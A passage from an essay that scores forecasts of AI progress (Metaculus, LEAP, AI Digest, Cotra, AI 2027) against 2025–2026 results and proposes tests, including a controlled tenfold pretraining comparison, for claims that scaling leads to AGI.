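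How much that advantage helps depends on the deadline. If Willison's guess is right, OpenAI's staff had Astra about six weeks before the public did. A lead of weeks or months helps with a forecast about the next release, but it can't help Altman much with March 2028, because nobody has yet trained the models that will decide the outcome. Amodei's forecast about code was wrong even though it looked only three to six months ahead, when a preview of the next model should have helped most. He knew what the models could do, but the forecast also depended on how quickly millions of programmers elsewhere would change their habits.

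#### Late or never

Five forecasts in the table have either passed their deadline or come true. Two came true on time: Altman's forecast of novel insights and OpenAI's forecast of an AI intern, although OpenAI was the judge of the intern forecast. Two came true late and in a narrower form. Claude wrote 90 percent of Anthropic's code 18 months after Amodei's speech, in which he had predicted six months at most. Agents began to put in more working time than people in OpenAI's research organization in about June 2026, roughly 17 months after Altman made a forecast with a 12-month limit. Musk's forecast of superhuman AI is a year past its deadline, and it is not known whether it will come true late or not at all.

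These dates would have been a poor basis for planning. If the automated researcher is delayed by the same proportions, it will arrive between about April 2029 and early 2033 instead of in March 2028. Two cases are far too few for a reliable correction, and both successes happened inside AI companies, which have the best tools and strong reasons to use them. In Benjamin Todd's larger sample of forecasts, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, so the delays may be shorter than these famous examples suggest.

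Skeptics also got the timing wrong. In March 2025 many programmers thought it absurd that a serious software company would let AI write 90% of its code this decade, and they were wrong by more years than Amodei was. But the predictions that came true late involve work where a person sets the task and can tell whether the result works. For the outstanding forecasts from Amodei, Hassabis and Musk to come true, AI must match people at nearly every kind of mental work, including choosing problems and judging ideas. We can't infer from a year's delay in writing code whether those abilities will also arrive a year or two late or whether, as the skeptics say, today's methods will never produce them.

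## What Metaculus, Epoch AI and expert panels predicted

Most people who answer forecasting surveys have less at stake than company leaders, who have products to sell, or the best-known skeptics, who have reputations and sometimes companies to protect. Even so, when Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, he found that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

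### Who makes the forecasts

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast. Each question has written resolution criteria, and the site combines the forecasts into a community prediction, giving recent ones more weight. About 1,900 people have forecast its main question about AGI. An open crowd can react to news within days, but it may include many people who know little about the subject. Traders on Manifold bet on many of the same questions, which provides a second set of forecasts.

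The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys that began in June 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and people in industry and policy, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts seem to take the surveys seriously, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each one.

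Some LEAP questions have no outside judge. For one, panelists read three scenarios for 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would eventually pick each as the best match for what happened. They expected 23 percent to pick the fastest scenario, which is different from giving it a 23 percent chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the difference in the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

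Two surveys cover people outside such a panel. AI Digest, which explains AI to the public, asks volunteers each winter to forecast figures for the coming year. The combined forecast is the median of the participants' own medians, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The other survey goes to researchers who have published at the main AI conferences. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

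Epoch AI extends the trends in its own data and usually gives a range, which can be wide. In one projection, it expected between 10 and 80 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027, depending on how much companies invest. Question writers on other platforms often use Epoch AI's estimates to decide outcomes, so a poor estimate can settle a question wrongly.

### The forecasts and the results

Most of the 2026 results below come from Todd, who scored his own forecasts and those of his fellow LEAP panelists in October. The AI Digest survey results come from a review by Epoch AI.

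| Subject | Forecaster | Forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% | High |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% | Low |
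| Cybench (hacking competition tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% | Low |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Low |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 2% | About 0.6% | High |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most LEAP panelists | 4% | 5.7% | Low |
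| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Low |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success, end of 2026 | Most LEAP panelists | About 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 | Low |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Low |
| Major open mathematics problem solved by AI | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 | 28 years late |
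| Large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026 | Most forecasters | None | None | Right |

The forecast for 2054 is the furthest off. More than 1,000 researchers answered that survey, and the question gave the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, as an example. A strict reader could object that Alpöge guided Claude to the proof. OpenAI's solution in September was to another Millennium problem, Navier-Stokes, but Todd notes that mathematicians could take years to validate it formally.

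LEAP's wording is less ambiguous. In 2025 its experts gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. Claude's part in the Riemann proof clearly counts as substantial assistance, so the 2027 forecast has a Brier score of 0.81.

On coding, the median LEAP expert was further off than Todd. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median forecast was for models to solve 14 percent of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent just after the survey closed in December 2025. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because it was five problems out of 15, and earlier models had together already solved three. Todd's figure of 53 percent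 probably refers to a different set of problems, but both scores were far above the forecasts for 2026.

The forecast for the 80 percent time horizon failed fastest. Panelists answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, when the record stood at an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR published a score of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Todd's forecast of six hours appears to be on track.

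#### Why the forecasts for 2025 look better

The AI Digest survey forecast benchmark scores well, with Cybench as the main exception. Epoch AI suggests the Cybench forecast missed because some participants didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would hesitate to report high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

The 421 participants were an unusual group. AI Digest found them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. About two thirds of them answered after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 had already beaten the median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement. The close result on FrontierMath is therefore due in large part to people who had seen o3's score of 24 percent.

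Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize who has argued that full automation is decades away, can expect the same benchmark scores as someone who thinks it is near, because he doubts that the scores show how close it is. People can therefore forecast benchmarks well whether or not they accept claim D, that scaling today's methods is enough for AGI.

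#### Cotra's ten tasks

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. They included five tasks that she gave AI about an 80 percent chance of doing by the end of the year and five harder ones that she gave a 20 percent chance. She scored all ten in August (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

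| Area | Task at 80 percent | State in August | Task at 20 percent | State in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 after 50 hours of play | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
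| Making games | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make a text adventure as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. Her probabilities look more accurate than that suggests, because they implied that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by the end of December, and by August about three of the easier ones and one of the harder ones were done. Her main error was in mathematics, where several systems got a perfect score at the Olympiad in July. Readers disputed the item about the paper because they doubted AI could explain its results well enough without help. OpenAI's manuscripts in October removed most of that doubt.

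Cotra did much of the grading with two AI models, whose grades sometimes differed. For example, only one rated it likely that an AI had organized a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it. She also warned that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

#### The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team's latest comparison of the scenario with events, finds that progress is running at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures the team includes and how it averages them. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

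The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Political change has been slower than the scenario predicted. China has not merged its AI projects into a national effort, as it does by mid-2026 in the scenario, and the leading laboratories are less secure against intruders than the scenario assumed. The team calls its forecast of public concern its biggest error. It has also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research when the scenario began, which makes actual progress look slower by comparison.

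The scenario described the outcome its authors thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast, so 75 percent of its pace is close to what several of them expected. They calculate that an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace, and in early 2028 at 60 percent of the scenario's pace. They define an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather give up its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

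#### Earlier records

Forecasters were already underestimating benchmark scores before reasoning models appeared. Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress for the funder Open Philanthropy, with 111 questions and prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed the 69 questions that had resolved. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated compute and the number of research papers, and overall they only narrowly beat chance. Prieto doubted that some of the compute questions were relevant, because they concerned supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations.

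Forecasts about money and politics have also tended to come true late. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review that ends with about ten predictions, has graded 69 of its own since 2018. It counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The usual problem was timing. For example, the 2023 report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, which was too early. In a grading that ended with the 2024 report, the predictions scored 75 percent on products and company behavior but 38 percent on investment and geopolitics.

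Benchmark forecasts can also be too early. Metaculus' question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved no, but models passed 85% within the next nine months.

### Why most forecasters expected too little

Todd attributes his errors partly to uncertainty about the trend. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra also attributes a miss to her choice of trend. In January she had forecast that the longest 50 percent time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and within about two months this looked much too low.

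Todd's other mistake was to think in percentage points. At low scores, a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. Scores have to level off near 100 percent, so there it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on the method of extrapolation. The best score rose from 2 percent in early December 2024 to 41 percent a year later. Another 39-point gain would give 80 percent at the end of 2026. The odds of a correct answer grew about 34-fold over the same year, from 0.02 to 0.69, and another 34-fold increase would give 96 percent. Models reached 94 percent by September. But a forecaster who started from the 24 percent announced for o3 later in December 2024 would have seen the odds only about double over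 the following year, and the same method would have given only 60 percent. The choice of starting point mattered more than the formula, and nobody could know in advance which one to trust.

The misses in the table also largely reflect a single mistake. A forecaster who assumes that models will improve slowly will underestimate progress on FrontierMath, coding and time horizons, and probably revenue as well. The bias predates 2026, since an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

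### Did forecasters choose measures that are easy to train on?

A skeptic can accept these results and still argue that they show little. Companies can train models to do well on a benchmark, so benchmark forecasts are partly forecasts of how hard companies will try. No one can train a model toward GDP or employment in the same way, and the forecasts for those turned out to be right.

Good evidence supports the first part of this objection. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath from Epoch AI and has access to most of its problems and solutions. Cotra's remark that easily specified tasks favor AI fits her own results, since AI proved the theorems but came nowhere near completing the wedding task. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, described a similar split in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. It expected time horizons of years or even decades by the end of 2026 on software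 tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but only hours or days where a model must succeed 90 percent of the time.

Other evidence counts against the objection. Companies have worked harder to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified than on any other benchmark in the table, yet the models scored below the forecast. The open mathematics problems had no known answers to train on. The AI Digest survey's revenue forecast was too low by almost half, and customers can stop paying for a model that only does well on tests.

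AI revenue is also small compared with GDP. In July, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at $100 billion a year, about a third of one percent of the American economy, and some of it came from other countries. AI companies could beat every revenue forecast for another year or two without a visible change in GDP.

The accurate GDP forecasts are weak evidence for the skeptics, because people who expect rapid progress made the same forecasts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median person in each group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but annual growth of only 2.5 percent, compared with about 2 percent in official and private forecasts. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate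 or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even assuming rapid progress, their median growth forecast was 3.3 percent, because they expected companies to take years to adopt the technology.

Both sides expected ordinary growth in 2026, so the likelihood ratio for that outcome is close to 1. The objection is right that the forecasts were most wrong on work that can be checked. Those errors are strong evidence for claim C (the whole package keeps improving models quickly) and much weaker evidence for claim D.

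### Open questions about the models of 2026 and 2027

The questions below have public criteria, and most resolve by the end of 2026. The Manifold medians are calculated from the odds traders gave each range.

| Question | Forecast | When | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026 | Manifold: about 174; Cotra: 169 | April 2026; January 2026 | Open; Epoch AI changed its method in November |
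| Best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 by the end of 2026 | Manifold: about 68% | May 2026 | Open |
| Longest time horizon at 50 percent success in 2026 | Manifold: about 20 hours; Cotra: 24 | Early 2026 | About a work week, on new tasks |
| Time horizon of 3 hours at 80 percent success in 2026 | Manifold: 86% | April 2026 | Met by Mythos Preview |
| Best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, before 2027 | Metaculus: 96.5% | Between late July and October 2026 | Open |
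| Time horizon of 8 hours at 80 percent success | LEAP: 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters), 2037 (public) | April to May 2026 | Open; perhaps already met |
| First "weakly general" AI | Metaculus: September 2027 | Between late July and October 2026 | Open |
| First general AI | Metaculus: November 2030 | Between late July and October 2026 | Open |

Changes in measurement make several of these predictions hard to settle. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* resolves to the official figure on December 31, but the resolver may adjust the scores if their meaning changes. Epoch AI began calculating the index with a new statistical model on November 4, so that clause may matter. In mid-2026 the AI 2027 team put the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year, which would put it in the high 160s at the end of December. Cotra would then be nearly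 right and the traders a little too optimistic, an exception to the usual pattern.

Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* concerns the hardest part of the benchmark, which Epoch AI added in the summer of 2025. The 94 percent in Todd's scoring appears to cover only the three original tiers, because his figure for the end of 2025 matches theirs. Tier 4 has more room to distinguish the models of 2027. The market's criteria allow tools and scaffolding within realistic limits, so a high score would support claim C but wouldn't show what pretraining contributed.

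Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* gave a 14 percent chance early in the year that the 50 percent time horizon would exceed 40 hours, and Cotra put her 80th percentile at about 40 hours. A result like November's was therefore possible but unlikely under both forecasts. Some of the increase could reflect METR's switch to longer tasks. In Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, one trader had expected METR to abandon the measure because its old tasks were too short.

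LEAP's forecasts for an eight-hour horizon at 80 percent success already look too late. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours in April, about 1.4 doublings short of eight. If the 80 percent horizon doubles about every four months, as the 50 percent horizon does, models would have passed eight hours around September or October 2026. But the 80 percent horizon could be growing more slowly, because it depends on models making fewer mistakes.

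#### The largest training run

Metaculus opened *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* (2021) almost six years ago but stopped taking forecasts on it in March 2025. In a newer question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), forecasters predict whether a developer will publish a model trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 1, 2027. The question is resolved using the developer's statement or, if there is none, Epoch AI's estimate, regardless of how confident Epoch AI is in it.

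The threshold is low for 2027. At the speed and utilization assumed earlier for Astra, 132,000 Blackwell chips running for 100 days would reach it, and OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for Astra. Someone will very probably train such a model in time, if no one has already. But the official answer will probably be based on one of Epoch AI's rougher estimates, so it could be wrong in either direction.

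A yes answer will show that the scale-up took place. A skeptic could agree with that and still deny claim B, that the lower loss from more pretraining produces abilities worth the cost of that pretraining.

### AGI dates and who changed their minds

The AGI dates on Metaculus depend on unusual definitions. The "weakly general" system must pass a set of older tests, including learning the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the question about the general system, which must be a single program that reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it with text, images and sound. The system must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car, so progress in mathematics alone can't meet the definition.

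The Metaculus crowd's date for general AI has moved back and forth. In February 2025, the median forecast on *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By June 2026 it had slipped to February 2033, even though benchmark scores had risen faster than most forecasters expected. Later that year it was November 2030, with a middle range from March 2028 to October 2036. Over the same months, the date for weakly general AI moved from June 2028 to September 2027. Whether the crowd's timelines appear to be shrinking therefore depends on which months are compared.

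LEAP's dates are much later, with a median forecast for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

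Those medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups considered 80 percent likely. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25 percent chance that it would arrive by 2039, so their overall probability for that date is about 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 percent. Their overall probability is about 40 percent by 2050 and reaches 50 percent around 2057. These figures are rough because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

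The panel gave these answers in April and May 2026, before the mathematical results of the autumn. Panelists also rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity. Over nine months, the average had already risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three quarters of the panelists stayed within one point of their earlier rating.

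Superforecasters have also been cautious about AI progress in their own field. In February 2026, LEAP asked them when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting, and their median answer was 2028. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) had objected to the way the institute summarized the February answers. Good Judgment manages superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

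Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's earlier view that models were getting more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. On November 13, 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

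Patel's new forecast depends on AI research being enough like mathematics, with results that a computer can check quickly and cheaply. The uneven success rates of OpenAI's agents suggest that only some AI research is like this. For the forecast to hold, the agents would have to catch up in their weaker areas by about the end of 2028.

Erdil still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on November 27, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that AI would accelerate its own development and surpass every human expert before 2029. In the spring, the LEAP experts gave roughly the same chance to a less demanding milestone by 2039, so Erdil, the cautious one in that debate, is far less cautious than the panel's median expert.

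People who already expected rapid progress have changed their forecasts unevenly. The Redwood researcher raised the estimated probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent. The AI 2027 team moved its dates only slightly earlier in its mid-2026 update. One of its three forecasters, Brendan, lowered the model's 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 percent because he thought the model was overconfident. AI was completing tasks earlier than Cotra had forecast, but she did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme outcomes. In January she had given a 10 percent chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left in the year, OpenAI's published success rates make that look very unlikely.

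## Which outcomes would settle which claims

Most unresolved forecasts leave the speaker a way to explain away a miss. A judge can limit this by writing down before the deadline what would count for or against the forecast and which excuse to expect. Skeptics mostly deny claim D (scaling today's methods is enough for AGI), but some go further. The programmer Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, expects broad agreement by the end of that year that language models have plateaued, which would count against claim C (the whole package keeps improving models quickly).

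Where a forecaster gave no threshold, the one in the table is a suggestion. "Against D" marks a forecast that would count against claim D if it came true.

| Due | Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it | Who can decide | Likeliest loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Epoch AI's capabilities index keeps its pace (C) | Top score in the high 160s or above | Top score still near the mid-year 161 | Epoch AI | Blaming November's change of method |
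| End of 2026 | Models solve most of FrontierMath Tier 4 (C) | About 68% or more | Under 50% | Epoch AI | Using tools or compute beyond realistic limits |
| February 2027 | Grok 5 passes Claude Opus 5.5 (C, weakly) | A higher overall rating | A lower rating, or no release | Artificial Analysis | Picking one favorable benchmark |
| Early 2027 | AI matches Nobel laureates in most fields (D) | Unguided, prize-level results in several sciences | Such results in mathematics only | Scientists in each field | Calling guided work independent |
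| Early 2027 | The industry accepts a change of paradigm (against D) | A leading developer's flagship no longer has a language model at its core | All flagships still do | Anyone, from product documents | Letting robotics firms stand for "the industry" |
| May 2027 | A general method for training world models (against D) | One published method works on video, sensor and medical data | Nothing published, or a new method for each kind of data | Researchers who rerun it | Citing unpublished work with partners |
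| June 2027 | Someone publishes a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP (needed to test B) | A developer's statement | No such model | The question's resolver | Relying on a rough estimate near the threshold |
| End of 2027 | Language models reach a plateau (against C) | The index gains under 8 points in 2027 | It gains 12 or more | Epoch AI | Pointing to whichever test moved least |
| End of 2027 | AI does eight of the ten tasks in the bet (D) | Eight successes | Seven or fewer | The agreed judges | Stretching "reliably" or "Pulitzer-caliber" |
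| End of 2027 | AI is superhuman at anything digital (D) | Wins in blind tests across digital occupations | One common digital job that skilled people do better | Testers who hire professionals | Reading "anything" as "most things" |
| End of 2027 | No reliable agents without world models (against D) | Agents fall short of 99% on unfamiliar day-long tasks | Language-model agents reach 99% | An outside tester such as METR | Saying the model has a hidden world model |
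| March 2028 | OpenAI has an automated AI researcher (C, and partly D) | Agents take whole projects from question to result | People still rescue most projects | Outside researchers with access to the logs | Stretching "under human supervision" |
| End of 2030 | Someone has built general AI (D) | Most of a panel agrees that a system meets a fixed definition | No such system | A standing panel such as LEAP | Switching to an easier definition |
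| June 2031 | Language models are largely obsolete (against D) | The best general systems have a different core | Language models still lead | Independent testers | Calling a language model with a new module a new paradigm |

Nobody has made a dated prediction about claim A (more pretraining keeps lowering the loss). The only predictions related to claim B (the lower loss produces abilities worth its cost) are about the size of a training run, which isn't enough to test it. Settling A and B takes an experiment.

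### A controlled comparison for A and B

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish the two claims in nearly the same way. They consider it easy to test whether loss follows a power law, but uninteresting unless lower loss brings new abilities. The stronger claim, that abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls, can't be proven false as stated because its supporters don't name the abilities or the scale in advance. They recommend that researchers register predictions before training and use several metrics, since an apparent jump in ability can come from the metric alone. When researchers scored GPT models' arithmetic by how close each answer came, instead of as right or wrong, the jump disappeared.

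The two models compared would differ only in pretraining compute, by a factor of ten. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a very small scale in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They chose chess because human games are plentiful and a computer can check each move. They trained models of 5 million to a billion parameters on records of games and taught them to write out possible continuations before moving. Then, for four of the model sizes, they ran the same kind of RL on chess puzzles, starting from many pretraining checkpoints.

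In the chess study, models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL considered and 0.99 at the largest. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL, and a billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics. This is good evidence that lower loss leads to better abilities where a computer can check the answers. But the study's largest pretraining run used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one ten-millionth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

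RL clearly raised the share of puzzles a model solved on its first attempt, but for the larger models it did little for the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, where extra pretraining often helped more. A test that counts only first attempts could therefore understate the value of pretraining in fields such as mathematics, where a proof checker can pick out a correct answer from many attempts.

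The two sides would have to agree on several details before the run:

- **How to spend the extra compute.** *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters that had read the same 50 billion tokens. The larger model started out better at mathematics but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to the small model's training produced a much larger gain. A scale-up that only enlarges the model may therefore do worse than one that also adds data.
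- **Which RL method to use.** *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that different methods level off at different ceilings, so a gain that appears with one method might not appear with another.
- **Where pretraining ends.** Many developers add a stage of synthetic reasoning data before RL, which they call mid-training. In a podcast conversation summarized by 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra estimated that this stage brings a model 80 percent of the way to its final state. Counting it as pretraining or as later training could reverse the conclusion.

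Claim B is also about cost, so the comparison needs a third model, built by taking the smaller model and spending the money for the extra pretraining on RL instead. If it matches the larger model, the scale-up worked but wasn't worth the money. The third model may be hard to beat. In the chess study, the best share of the budget to spend on RL for a 20-million-parameter model rose from 5 to 32 percent as the budget grew.

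#### An imagined tenfold scale-up

Suppose a developer predicts from smaller runs that a model with ten times its predecessor's pretraining compute, and the same later training, will score 10 points higher on a set of new tasks, and then trains that model. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) follows this order for RL. It fits formulas to small and medium runs, checks them against runs with ten times the compute, and then compares a single run at a hundred times the compute with the forecast.

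The probabilities in the next table are illustrative, not anyone's actual forecast. The skeptic here doubts claim B.

| Gain in score | Proponent's probability | Skeptic's probability | How far the odds move | Probability that the proponent is right, from an even start | Same, with a noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points (on trend) | 70% | 20% | 3.5 to 1 for the proponent | 78% | 70% |
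| 5 points (half of trend) | 25% | 50% | 2 to 1 for the skeptic | 33% | 43% |
| None | 5% | 30% | 6 to 1 for the skeptic | 14% | 21% |

The half-trend result is the most likely to cause an argument, because the developer could truthfully announce that the larger model is better. Writing down the probabilities beforehand shows that this outcome would favor the skeptic.

The odds also depend on which skeptic makes the forecast. Someone like Sutskever, who expects scaling to keep bringing improvements, might give the full gain a 55 percent chance. The same result would then favor the proponent by only about 1.3 to 1. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether larger pretraining still improves models, but it can't do much to settle whether they also need something else.

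Measurement error weakens every result. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), a study of coding agents, cites repeated runs of an unchanged agent whose scores differed by up to 6 points, which is more than the gap between the full gain and half of it. Liu and Han calculate that a 445-task test detects a difference of about 5 points 80 percent of the time, while a 45-task test misses a difference of a dozen points about half the time. The last column assumes that a full gain or no gain is mistaken for half of trend 20 percent of the time, and that half of trend is mistaken for each of the others 20 percent of the time. The odds then move by only 2.3, 1.3 and 3.8 to 1. Repeated runs and more tasks would recover most of the strength lost to measurement error.

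The developer should also report the loss on text that neither model was trained on. If the loss falls as predicted but the score doesn't rise, claim A holds and claim B becomes less likely. If the loss doesn't match the prediction, the scaling law failed for that run, though a proponent could reasonably ask whether the run had enough good data. A second laboratory that also got the full gain would bring the odds to about 12 to 1 if the two results were independent, but they wouldn't be fully independent because laboratories train on much the same text.

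### How much slowdown would count against C

A consistent index of capability can test claim C because the claim doesn't depend on which ingredient produces the gains. The top score on Epoch AI's index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. A rise of fewer than 8 points in a year would mean that most of the speedup that came with reasoning models was gone, a rise of 12 or more would mean that it had lasted, and anything in between would leave the question open.

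The measurement should cover at least a year, because scores rise in steps when companies release models. If scores rise 14 points a year, a two-month delay in a release moves a little over 2 points into the next period. That is a third of the expected gain over six months but a sixth of the gain over a year.

METR's time horizon would be a useful second measure. It grows eightfold in a year if it doubles every four months, and less than threefold if each doubling takes more than seven and a half months. C should count as wrong only if both measures slow down, since either can mislead on its own. Epoch AI would also have to calculate the scores at the start and end of the year with the same method. The forecast should be void if a government or a company halts training for months.

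Improvements in scaffolding alone probably don't explain METR's trend. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher compared these commercial coding agents with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. Running Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple loop of actions and results in 50.7 percent of resampled comparisons. Running GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5 percent. The researcher cautioned that people normally use these products interactively, while METR's agents work alone.

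### Do hybrid systems count as scaling?

Claim D is the hardest to settle because, even if a language model with a proof checker and ordinary software passes a test that both sides had accepted, proponents will credit the model and skeptics will credit the checker.

#### The case for neurosymbolic AI

Marcus made his prediction in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), more than two years before the Riemann proof, so he didn't invent the explanation afterward. He later found support in leaked source code. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* describes a 3,167-line file at the center of Claude Code that consists largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points, and concludes, "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

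Symbolic components can also greatly reduce the training data a system needs. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes work by Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, on questions such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. A neural network alone needed 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy. A hybrid that used a network to recognize the objects and a symbolic program to reason about them needed a tenth as many, and reached 92 percent with a hundredth. If that held for harder problems, a developer could use this kind of design to match results that others get by scaling.

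#### The case for scaling

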